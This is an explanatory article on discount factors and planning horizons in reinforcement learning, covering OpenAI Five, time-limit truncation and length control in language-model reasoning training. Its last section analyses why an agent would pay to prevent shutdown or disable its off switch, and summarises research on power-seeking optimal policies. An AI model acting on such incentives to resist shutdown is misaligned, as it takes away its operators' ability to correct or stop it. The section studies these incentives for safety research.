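For most of the training, the reward for winning had almost no weight at the start of a game. The networks could still learn because they also received rewards during the game, such as for collecting resources and killing opponents. When OpenAI trained a one-against-one version with a reward only for winning or losing, that version learned about ten times more slowly and reached a lower level.

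### The horizon experiments

To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993) and continued its training with several different horizons. They then measured how often each new version beat the original agent. The win rate rose with the horizon up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, but the gains got smaller.

Results from a second agent suggest that the longest horizons weren't necessary. Berner and colleagues trained it from scratch in two months, with about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five, and raised its horizon only from 180 to 360 seconds. It won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. The researchers concluded that raising the horizon from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because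 the second agent also had the final network design and game rules from the start.

### Why a long horizon makes learning harder

A higher γ makes returns noisier. In the earlier example where a coin flip decides whether each reward is 0 or 2, the discounted return has a variance of 250 at γ = 0.998 and 1,667 at γ = 0.9997. To estimate the difference in average return between two actions with a standard error of 0.5, we need about 2,000 runs with each action at γ = 0.998 and about 13,300 at γ = 0.9997.

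A higher discount factor also makes it harder to tell which actions earned a reward. If the team destroys a building, that reward counts for at least half its value in the returns of the previous 2,310 steps at γ = 0.9997, compared with 346 steps at γ = 0.998. Most of the actions in those steps probably had nothing to do with the building, and identifying the ones that mattered requires averaging over many games.

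Errors in the value estimates are a further problem. Most methods update the estimate for a state before the full return is known, by moving it towards r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping, and it carries any error in V(s′) over into V(s). These errors add up just as mistakes in the rewards do, so an error of 0.01 in the same direction at every update grows to 5 at γ = 0.998 and 33 at γ = 0.9997.

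Recent experiments show the same trade-offs on a smaller scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains a network to adjust a search algorithm's settings while it runs. Larger discount factors helped the network plan over long runs but made learning less stable. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) varies how many steps a learned model simulates for each policy update. On all but one of the tasks, increasing the number of steps from 1 to 9 steadily reduced the systematic error in the updates and increased the random error.

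### Planning less far ahead when data is scarce

Planning with a γ lower than the task's can produce a better policy even when computing time is not a constraint. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which is part of the task and is used to judge policies, from the guidance discount factor, which the planning algorithm uses. They study an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from data and follows the policy that is best in the estimated model.

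Their explanation is that γ controls how many policies the planner is in effect choosing from. At γ = 0, the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so if the rewards are fixed and there are no ties, only one policy can be best, whatever the transition probabilities. As γ rises with the rewards still fixed, more policies become best for some set of transition probabilities, and those that could be best at a lower γ still can be.

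A policy that is best at γ = 0.9 is also best at γ = 0.99 in a slowed version of the same process. In the slowed version, whatever the action, the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 (about 0.909) at each step and still collects its reward. Every policy is then worth exactly ten times what it was worth in the original process, so the same policy is best.

With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies. Unless the highest reward is available in every state, at least 256 of them can be best when γ is close enough to 1. With so many candidates and little data, a poor policy can easily look best by chance, which statisticians call overfitting.

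Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on how much less the policy chosen by this procedure is worth than the best one. The bound has two parts. The first is R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. If the task has γ = 0.99 and the planner uses 0.9, that difference is 100 − 10 = 90. The second part comes from errors in the model. It grows roughly with the square of the planner's effective horizon and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. An intermediate γ therefore gives the lowest bound, and that γ rises with the amount of data.

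The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing γ. In an example with ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a planner that uses γ = 0.9, the loss can never exceed 100. At 95% confidence, and counting all 1,024 policies, the bound falls below 100 only after the agent has tried each action about 2,700 times in each state.

The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. For each problem they collected data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, each with ten random actions, and planned with guidance discount factors from 0 to 0.99. In a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as the guidance factor increased. On average the best factor was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. Even with 50 runs, or about 25 samples of each action in each state,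 0.99 was not the best choice.

These random problems probably favour short horizons. Each action can lead to five of the ten states, so after a few steps, where the agent started makes little difference. The corridor favours long horizons, because a robot with γ = 0.9 never reaches its goal there, even with a perfect model.

The designer has to choose a good γ without knowing the true process. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with two, and tested the policies on a model built from the third. This method came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. They warn that a small test set can give a biased estimate of a policy's value.

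### A lower γ as regularisation

Regularisation means restricting how closely a model fits its data so that it does better on new cases. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) proves that lowering γ in temporal-difference learning is exactly equivalent to one form of regularisation. Temporal-difference learning moves V(s) by a small multiple of the error r + γV(s′) − V(s).

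Suppose the task has γ = 0.99 but the learner uses 0.9. Multiplying the learner's error by 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 gives

1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − 1.1V(s) = [1.1r + 0.99V(s′) − V(s)] − 0.1V(s).

The bracket is the ordinary error at γ = 0.99, with every reward 10% larger. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, as a penalty of 0.05·V(s)² would. If the learner with the penalty also divides its step size by 1.1, the two methods produce the same estimates at every update.

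The penalty applies only to states in the data, and more strongly to those that appear often. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help less when the data covers the states unevenly. They tested this on random 4×4 grids with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, and the results matched their prediction. Both a lower γ and a standard penalty on the size of the learner's parameters clearly improved the value estimates when data was scarce.

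A lower γ also helped more in grids where the agent's starting position affects its location for a long time. Amit and colleagues suggest that a short data set is less representative in such grids, so the estimates are noisier.

Amit and colleagues then trained simulated robots on at most 200,000 steps of experience, which is little for this kind of task, and scored them by undiscounted reward. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with all 200,000 steps, but lower values generally did better with fewer, for example 0.8 on a four-legged robot. Results varied a lot between robots, and Amit and colleagues recommend testing several values of γ for each task.

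*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) examines which tasks allow an agent to use a short horizon with little loss. Its bound on that loss depends on how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. If actions have no such effect, an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing by ignoring the future. This could be true of a product recommender if its recommendations don't affect which customer comes next.

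Lefebvre and Durand also argue that short horizons are more attractive when an agent can't see the full state. Such an agent sees an average over several possible states, so its actions can seem less influential than they are, but not more. The argument is suggestive at best, because it relies on upper bounds, one of which they call quite loose. OpenAI Five saw only part of the map and still did better with longer horizons. The amount of training data may explain this, since even the early version played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day.

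Data also accumulates during training, which is a reason to start with a low γ and raise it later. Amit and colleagues trace this idea to work from 1997 and cite OpenAI Five as a large modern example.

### Learning over several horizons at once

Learning values for several discount factors at once helps an agent approximate hyperbolic discounting. Moghimi and colleagues point out that predicting returns over several horizons also gives a network extra training and can improve how it represents the state.

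Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use several horizons to avoid choosing γ by hand. They first tried ten discount factors, with effective horizons from 2 steps to infinity, on three tasks in a grid world:

- Collecting 40 scattered items within 5,000 steps went best with horizons of 16 and 32 steps.
- Reaching a distant goal while avoiding lava went best with horizons between 32 and 512 steps.
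- Reaching a large reward before it disappeared, and then collecting small ones, went best with a horizon of 128 steps.

Their agent keeps a separate table of values for each discount factor. A small network takes the current state as input and outputs a weight for each table, and the agent acts on the weighted average. The network learns from an undiscounted error, so the agent's overall objective has γ = 1 even though most of the tables discount.

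Samiei and colleagues ran this agent through the three tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes of each. It scored between 36 and 40 out of 40 throughout, about as well as the best single discount factors. On the third task it always got the large reward, but in five of the ten runs it gave most of the weight to discount factors that had done worse on their own. The researchers reset the exploration and learning rates at every switch and chose the learning rates separately for each task, so the agent did not adapt entirely by itself. They did not compare it with other methods that adjust γ automatically. *Q(γ_H)* (2026) continues the work on such mixtures, using entropy to guide the mixing.

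### When a time limit stops the run

OpenAI Five learned from segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, without waiting for the game to finish. At γ = 0.9997, the first 256 steps carry only about 7% of the total weight, so the estimated value of the segment's last state has to cover the other 93%.

Many training runs stop for a similar reason. A designer may reset a simulated robot every few hundred steps so that it experiences more varied situations, although the task could have continued. Stopping a run from outside is truncation, while termination means that the task itself has ended. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the estimate V(s) should move towards

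r, if the task has ended, and
r + γV(s′), if the task continues or only the run has stopped.

If the update target is r alone at a time limit, as it is at a true ending, the agent learns that nothing follows the time limit. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step of an endless task with γ = 0.99, so the correct value is 100. The designer resets it every 200 steps, and the robot can't tell how much time is left. One update in 200 then wrongly uses r alone, and the estimate settles where V = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V, which gives V ≈ 67. The resets have the same effect on the estimate as a 1 in 200 chance that the task really ends at each step. With the same resets and γ = 0.9997, the estimate is about 189, while the correct value is about 3,333.

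Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a common mistake. They trained the one-legged Hopper robot in runs of only 200 steps. With the correct target value at the time limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one goal after another. An agent trained in runs of 50 steps reached far more goals in tests of 1,000 steps if it used the correct target value.

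The mistake also affects methods that store and reuse past experience. As the agent improves, it reaches the time limit in different states and at different rates, so its old data becomes misleading. In a simple grid, performance with the mistake fell quickly as the store grew, while the size of the store made almost no difference with the correct target.

If the time limit is part of the task, r is the right target at the limit, but the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues give an example in which an agent gets 0 for waiting and 1 for jumping. After the jump, it gets −1 at every step until time runs out. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, which requires knowing when that step is. On Hopper, an agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance. This makes sense only when the task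 ends at a fixed time, which isn't the case for a robot that has to keep going.

A small grid shows both cases. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching one corner, 20 for reaching the opposite corner, and −1 for each move, and a run stops after three steps. An agent that knows the remaining time goes to the nearest goal it can reach and otherwise stays put. An agent that treats the limit as an interruption heads for the corner with the reward of 50. The standard agent, which treats the limit as a true ending but doesn't know the remaining time, goes to the nearest goal even when it can't get there.

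Current software generally distinguishes termination from truncation. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for reinforcement learning, sets the value of the next state to zero after termination and requires an estimate of it after truncation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* calls this standard practice for methods that reuse old data. Kernbach and colleagues instead run the simulation past the limit, which is useful when no reliable value estimate exists yet.

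### Part of the goal or a setting of the algorithm

OpenAI wanted its agent to win, and a win after 45 minutes counts as much as one after 20. But with γ = 0.9997, the earlier win is worth about 29 times as much when discounted to the start of the game. This was artificial discounting in Dewanto and Gallagher's sense, because the discount factor was a setting of the learning algorithm. Berner and colleagues judged each value of γ by the agent's win rate, so they could change it during training without changing the goal.

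Berner and colleagues also used a discount factor to define a prediction goal. They trained the networks to predict whether each hero would soon help to destroy a particular building, with "soon" defined by a discount with a two-minute horizon. A longer horizon would have changed what the networks were meant to predict, so having more data would not have been a reason to use one.

If γ is only a setting, the designer needs a separate measure for choosing it, such as the win rate or the undiscounted reward. Discounted returns can't be compared directly across values of γ, because the same positive rewards add up to more at a higher γ.

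## Language models that end their own answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and ends its own answer by producing a special end-of-sequence token, whereas a Dota 2 match ends under the rules of the game. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as an MDP. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The end-of-sequence token leads to a terminal state.

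A model might never produce the end-of-sequence token, so in practice training imposes a maximum response length, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes. This limit makes every policy proper, because every response must end.

The model usually gets a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its total then can't exceed 1 however long the answer is, so the sum would be finite even without a token limit. The limit ensures that the answer ends and can be graded. If every token carried a fixed penalty, the limit would also keep the sum finite, because the penalties for an answer that never ended would add up to infinity.

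The total is finite even without discounting, so γ can be 1, and the expected return is then the probability of a correct answer. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models use γ = 1 and that researchers rarely try other values.

An undiscounted reward does not favour a correct answer of 200 tokens over one of 20,000. Even so, answers often get longer during training, and the learning algorithm may be partly responsible. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on four problems it never solved, so every answer got the same reward of −0.5. The loss, which the algorithm minimises, fell as the answers grew longer.

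The model was trained with PPO, which commonly spreads the final reward back over the tokens with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, with λ = 0.95, and then averages over the whole answer. The weights add up to at most 20. If the value estimates stay near zero, a wrong answer with a reward of −0.5 gets an average of −0.5 × 20/1,000 = −0.01 per token when it is 1,000 tokens long, and −0.001 when it is 10,000 tokens long. The average therefore favors longer answers when they are wrong and shorter ones when they are correct.

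### The price of a token

With γ below 1, a correct answer after K tokens is worth γ^K, and a wrong answer is worth 0 at any length. A correct 1,000-token answer is worth 0.90 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.37 at γ = 0.999.

Suppose a model can answer in 500 tokens with 80% accuracy or in 1,000 tokens with 90% accuracy.

| γ | 80% accuracy, 500 tokens | 90% accuracy, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
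| 0.9999 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| 0.99976 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| 0.999 | 0.485 | 0.331 |

The shorter answer has the higher discounted value when 0.8γ^500 is greater than 0.9γ^1000. This happens when γ^500 is below 8/9, or γ is below about 0.99976. The effective horizon at that threshold is about 4,200 tokens, so discounting can reduce accuracy by 10 percentage points even when the horizon is more than four times the length of the longer answer.

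For γ close to 1, each extra token reduces the expected reward by about 1 − γ times the probability that the answer is correct. At γ = 0.9999, 500 extra tokens are worthwhile if they multiply the accuracy by at least 1.051, which means raising it from 80% to 84.1% on an easy question, but only from 10% to 10.5% on a hard one. Discounting therefore penalizes extra tokens less on hard questions, because the expected reward is smaller.

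If wrong answers get a reward of −1 instead of 0, discounting makes a late mistake better than an early one. At γ = 0.999, a mistake is worth −0.90 after 100 tokens and −0.37 after 1,000, so a model that can't solve a problem gets a higher return by stalling.

### Accuracy first, length second

Ayoub and colleagues worked out what discounting favours as γ approaches 1. Let p be the probability of a correct answer within the token limit, and let L be the average length of the correct answers, including the end-of-sequence token. The expected return is then approximately

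p·[1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

With ε = 1 − γ, a correct answer with n tokens before the last one is worth (1 − ε)ⁿ, which differs from 1 − nε by at most n(n − 1)ε²/2. Averaging over the correct answers and multiplying by p gives the formula. With a token limit of H, the total error is at most (H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)²/2. For a limit of 2,048 tokens, this bound is about 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 it is about 2, which is more than any possible return, so it guarantees nothing useful.

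The theorem follows from the two terms. A Blackwell optimal policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Suppose another policy is more accurate. As γ approaches 1, the length term goes to zero but the difference in p remains, so the other policy eventually has the higher return, which is a contradiction. Now suppose another policy is equally accurate but its correct answers are shorter on average. The p terms cancel, and the other policy has the higher return because of the length term, which is again a contradiction. Every Blackwell optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers on average.

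A network can't represent every possible policy, so Ayoub and colleagues prove this for any restricted set of policies. They need the set to be finite to guarantee that a Blackwell optimal policy exists. The set is finite if the deployed model always picks its most likely token, because a fixed vocabulary and a token limit allow only finitely many such policies.

Ayoub and colleagues conclude that, up to a point that depends on the model and the question, there is no trade-off between accuracy and length. The theorem supports this only in a narrow sense, because length counts only when two policies have exactly the same accuracy, and they rarely do. If one policy is right 90.01% of the time in 10,000 tokens and another is right 90% of the time in 100 tokens, the first is the Blackwell optimal choice. Discounting favors it only when γ is within about 0.00000001 of 1, and most people would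 surely prefer the second policy. Experiments are needed to find out how much of an answer a model can cut without losing accuracy.

The theory is also little help in choosing γ. Ayoub and colleagues adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound, which depends on the number of states, but here the states are all the texts the model could write. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion texts of just two tokens.

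### The training recipe and its results

In the experiments, the reward for an answer is

γ^K × (reward for correctness) + (reward for format),

where K counts only the reasoning tokens, which the model writes between special tags. The tokens of the final answer are free. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by between 0.5 and 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out tags that the grader needed, or shortened the answer itself by dropping zeros from large numbers.

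The researchers trained with GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. They added a penalty to keep the model close to a recent copy of itself, because a model trained to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Discounted training produces shorter answers, so they also generated more of them where necessary to train both versions on a similar number of tokens.

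To choose γ, they looked for the value furthest from 1 that kept accuracy on the training questions at least as high as without discounting. Equal accuracy in training is therefore a result of the selection. The test questions are the real evidence:

| Model | Test | Accuracy (%), γ = 1 | Accuracy (%), discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
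| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
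| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Answers got between 13% and 43% shorter. Accuracy fell slightly for Qwen2.5 7B on MATH and for both larger models on OLYMPIAD, where Phi-4 lost 1.2 points. The big gains call for some caution because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 5.3 points is fewer than two problems. In a separate test with the small model Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could also reduce accuracy, as the 80% and 90% example suggests.

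### Giving up on a line of reasoning

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, got much worse results from discounting. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned to reason at length, using a reward for correctness and a penalty for repetition, each with its own discount factor. With the penalty's factor fixed at 0.99, accuracy on the MATH-500 test was 57.8% when the correctness reward had γ = 1, 55.2% at γ = 0.999 and 47.9% at γ = 0.99. The model had scored 50.4% before this training, so training with γ = 0.99 lowered its accuracy.

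The researchers also counted how often the model wrote "alternatively", as a sign that it was switching to a new approach. The count rose as γ fell. The model was dropping approaches that didn't lead to an answer quickly.

A small calculation shows why it might do this. Suppose the current approach needs 300 more tokens and has a 90% chance of success, while a quick guess needs 50 tokens and has a 10% chance. At γ = 0.999, the approach is worth 0.67 and the guess 0.10. At γ = 0.99, the approach is worth 0.044 and the guess 0.061, so the model does better by guessing.

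The two experiments also assign reward to tokens differently. Ayoub and colleagues discount the reward once for the whole answer, so every token receives the same amount. Yeo and colleagues discount the reward for each token by its distance from the end of the answer. In an answer of 1,000 tokens at γ = 0.99, the last few tokens receive almost the full reward and the first receives about 0.00004 of it. Yeo and colleagues suspect this causes the trouble, because the early steps that make a correct answer possible receive almost no reward.

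The repetition penalty worked better with some discounting. With γ = 1 for correctness, MATH-500 accuracy was 55.7% when the penalty had no discount, 58.0% when its discount factor was 0.999 and 57.8% when it was 0.99. This makes sense because the tokens that cause a repetition are usually close to it, while the idea that solves a problem may come thousands of tokens before the answer.

The discount can also vary from token to token. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) multiplies each token's weight in training by a factor that falls when the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. Tokens that follow a long uncertain passage have less influence on learning. Like White's transition-dependent discounts, these depend on what has happened so far and not just on the number of steps.

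### Discounting guesses instead of tokens

A language model that plays a game or uses tools takes several turns, each of which may be thousands of tokens long. The designer can treat a token, a turn or the whole interaction as one action, as Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM*, a collection of training tasks for such agents. This choice determines what a discount factor discourages.

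A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, was trained to guess a number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was higher or lower. Binary search, which always guesses the middle of the remaining range, needs at most six guesses. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per turn, the model learned binary search. In a sample game with γ = 0.999, the model used all ten of its guesses and repeated one.

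Liu and colleagues explain that an agent with γ = 0.999 has little incentive to finish early. At γ = 0.9, success on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 and success on the tenth is worth 0.39. At γ = 0.999, the values are 0.995 and 0.991, a difference that noise in training can easily hide. But binary search is the best policy at both discount factors, and an agent that runs out of guesses gets nothing even without discounting. The lower γ seems to have made the best policy easier to learn, as in OpenAI Five's early training.

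A discount of 0.9 helped here, while 0.99 did so much damage in Yeo and colleagues' experiment, mostly because the first was applied per turn and the second per token. If a turn takes 200 tokens, 0.9 per turn is equivalent to about 0.9995 per token, while 0.99 per token is equivalent to 0.13 per turn. Discounting per turn also meant that the number-guessing agent could write up to 4,096 tokens before each guess without losing any reward, so it had no reason to cut its thinking short.

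Many researchers train such agents with GRPO and treat the whole interaction as one action. According to Liu and colleagues, this in effect fixes γ at 1, and researchers usually tune the maximum number of turns instead until the agent becomes efficient. The restriction looks avoidable, since Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO and multiplied the final reward by γ^K, and one could likewise multiply it by γ raised to the number of turns. Every turn would still receive the same credit, though, and Liu and colleagues found that this limited GRPO's performance in games that give rewards along the way.

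### Charging for each token

The designer can instead keep γ = 1 and subtract a small penalty c for every token. The expected return is then the accuracy minus c times the expected length. In the earlier example, the longer answer adds 0.1 in accuracy and 500 tokens, so it has a higher expected return than the shorter one if c is below 0.0002.

Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, and both do put accuracy first when they are small enough. But discounting leaves the reward for a wrong answer at 0, while a per-token penalty lowers it by as much as the reward for a correct answer of the same length. Suppose a hard problem takes 2,000 tokens and the model solves it 30% of the time. With a penalty of c = 0.0002 per token, an attempt is worth 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the model does better to stop at once and get 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9998,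 the attempt is worth 0.3 × 0.9998^2000 ≈ 0.20, so the model does better to try. The per-token penalty causes the same problem as in the grid, where a large enough penalty per step sent the agent into the −1 exit.

Some methods reduce this risk by penalising length only in correct answers, or by penalising it less on hard questions. ALP does the second by multiplying the length penalty by the model's current accuracy on the question. The penalty per token is therefore nine times as large on a question that the model gets right 90% of the time as on one that it gets right 10% of the time. Discounting has almost the same effect without any additional mechanism, because the expected reward lost per token is also proportional to the chance of success.

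The length a model needs has to be found by experiment. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. In many of the tests, accuracy rose with average answer length to a peak, then levelled off or fell. On the AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3 4B scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% with no penalty and answers of more than 12,000. Penalties that pushed answers well below the best length reduced accuracy. The models often stopped before their attempts had settled on one answer, though they didn't give up outright.

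At the longest lengths, the most common answer across repeated attempts was correct more often, but individual attempts differed from it more. The best answer length is therefore probably longer for someone who runs the model many times and takes the most common answer than for someone who runs it once.

Georgiev and colleagues' case for physical costs seems stronger here than for the robot in the corridor, because tokens have a market price. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and a correct answer is worth $1. Then c is 0.00001, and 500 extra tokens cost half a cent for a gain of 10 cents. With costs like these, stopping early is a failure only if c is too high. If a correct answer is worth less than the tokens needed to produce it, the model is right to stop.

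A token limit also works as a crude length penalty. Yeo and colleagues trained two models with a plain reward for correctness, and both lengthened their reasoning until many answers exceeded the 16,000-token window and accuracy fell. The share of answers over the limit then stopped rising, which suggests that the lost rewards were limiting length. To get more control, the researchers designed a reward that falls with length for correct answers and rises with length for wrong ones, so that the model keeps reasoning when it is likely to be wrong. This made training more stable, but after enough training the model began to pad its answers to hard questions with repetition. The researchers added the repetition penalty to stop this.

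Yang and colleagues list gentler ways to limit answer length. One method gives no reward to answers above a cap and lowers the cap from round to round. Another applies a penalty that grows with the length of the excess.

A discount factor can also help predict how much of an answer is left. The remaining length L has no convenient upper bound, but 1 − γ^L always lies between 0 and 1. *Length Value Model* (2026) trains a network on targets of this kind and chooses γ so that the target is 0.99 for an answer longer than 99% of the others. If that length is 10,000 tokens, γ is about 0.9995. A larger γ gave better predictions early in an answer, and a smaller one did better near the end.

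### Agents that work for hours

An agent that writes software or searches the web may work for hours and produce a million tokens over hundreds of turns. With γ = 0.9999 per token, success after a million tokens keeps less than 10⁻⁴³ of its value. To keep half, γ would have to be about 0.9999993. Discounting per turn is more manageable, but after 500 turns the 0.9 that suited a guessing game leaves about 10⁻²³ of the value, while 0.999 leaves 0.61.

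The unit of discounting matters more in long tasks because tokens, turns and time no longer rise together. Suppose an agent can check a repair to a program in two equally reliable ways, each taking one turn. Running all the tests takes 50 tokens and 20 minutes, while reasoning through the code takes 5,000 tokens and 2 minutes. Discounting per token favours the tests, per minute favours the reasoning, and per turn favours neither. Discounting per turn may also encourage the agent to pack a lot of work into one long command, even where smaller steps would reveal mistakes sooner.

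A cap on turns or time guarantees that an attempt ends but doesn't reward finishing early. With a cap of 10 turns, success on turn 6 and success on turn 10 both earn a reward of 1. If a task needs 12 turns, every attempt gets 0, and GRPO learns nothing from attempts that all get the same reward.

If the cap only saves computing time, stopping the agent is truncation, and the training method should estimate the value of the state where the run stopped. GRPO does not estimate this value, and Yang and colleagues find that methods without such an estimate dominate current practice.

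Training research from 2026 mostly keeps γ = 1 and controls length with caps and penalties. Nohara and colleagues, for example, capped answers at 16,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues describe discounting as a largely unexplored way to control length and suggest studying how it interacts with penalties. Most of this work concerns single answers of a few thousand tokens, but GEM includes some tasks of more than 100 turns. It uses γ = 0.9 per turn for games and for questions that require a search engine, and γ = 1 for everything else. A discount factor of 0.9 per turn would almost certainly be too low for work that lasts several hours, and whether a factor closer to 1 would do better than a simple cap is still an open question.

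## Shutdown and limited horizons: what an agent gains by continuing

A cap on turns or time ends a run regardless of what the agent does. But an agent that works for hours may be able to influence when its run ends, for example by preventing its operator from switching it off. Shutdown is then a terminal state whose timing depends partly on the agent.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and its operator will switch it off after the current step unless it pays a cost c now to prevent this. If it accepts shutdown, its return is 1. If it pays, it gets 1 − c now and 1 at every later step, for a return of

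1 − c + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 − c + γ/(1 − γ).

Paying is therefore better whenever c is less than γ/(1 − γ).

A shutdown threat can affect the agent's choices even when it isn't immediate. Suppose the operator has a 1% chance of using the off switch after each step, and the agent can give up some reward to disable it permanently. With the switch in place, the weight on later rewards is multiplied by 0.99γ per step instead of γ. The agent would give up at most the difference between the discounted sums of reward with and without the switch.

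| γ | Most it would pay to stop an immediate shutdown | Most it would pay to disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 909 |

The first amount is finite for every γ below 1, but it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A lower γ reduces how much reward the agent will give up to prevent shutdown, but it doesn't change which outcome the agent prefers. If the agent can prevent shutdown without giving up any reward, any γ above 0 makes doing so worthwhile.

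The agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown only if shutdown is worth less than continuing. With a reward of −1 per step, the same agent would accept an extra penalty to be shut down, just as adding a constant to every reward changed death from the worst outcome to the best. A designer could also compensate the agent for shutting down. In the first example, when c is 0, a single reward of 1/(1 − γ) on arrival in the shutdown state makes the two options equal. At γ = 0.99 this reward is 100, and if it were 101, the agent would try to get itself shut down. An older proposal called utility indifference continually adjusts the compensation to keep the two options equal, but this gives the agent no reason to keep the off switch working.

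### Do most reward functions favour staying on?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) asks whether the incentive to stay on holds across many reward functions. In its main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state, and can't come back from any of them. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay forever, and the left-hand room has one, so there are four including shutdown. Like any other state, shutdown has a reward that the agent receives at every step it spends there, and that reward doesn't have to be zero.

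A reward function's rewards can be reassigned among the states in different ways. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of the possible reassignments favour the first option as favour the second.

The clearest results are for an agent that maximises average reward, the limiting case as γ approaches 1. Such an agent chooses shutdown only if no other place to stay has a higher reward. If shutdown is strictly the best of the four, swapping its reward with that of any of the other three means it is no longer the best. Every reassignment of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has three partners that don't, so at most a quarter of them favour it. Turner and colleagues proved a limit of one half, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) improved it to a quarter in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers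 Tend To Seek Power*. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive leaves far more possibilities open, perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying at once.

At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next state, which is either shutdown or the entrance to one of the rooms. If all the rewards differ, shutdown is best in a third of the reassignments, regardless of how many places the agent could reach later.

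For values of γ between these extremes, Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal only if the environment has an exact symmetry. When two actions are compared, everything the agent could do after one must have a copy, with the same timing, among the things it could do after the other. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to satisfy. The average-reward results apply more widely because they depend only on where the agent can end up, not on timing.

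Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best future return the agent can get from there, averaged over reward functions and divided by γ/(1 − γ). That divisor equals the break-even cost above, and dividing by it turns a total into an amount per step. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. At γ = 0.99, the difference of 1/6 per step adds up to 16.5.

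They also conjecture that, for γ near 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They don't prove this.

### Objections to counting reward functions

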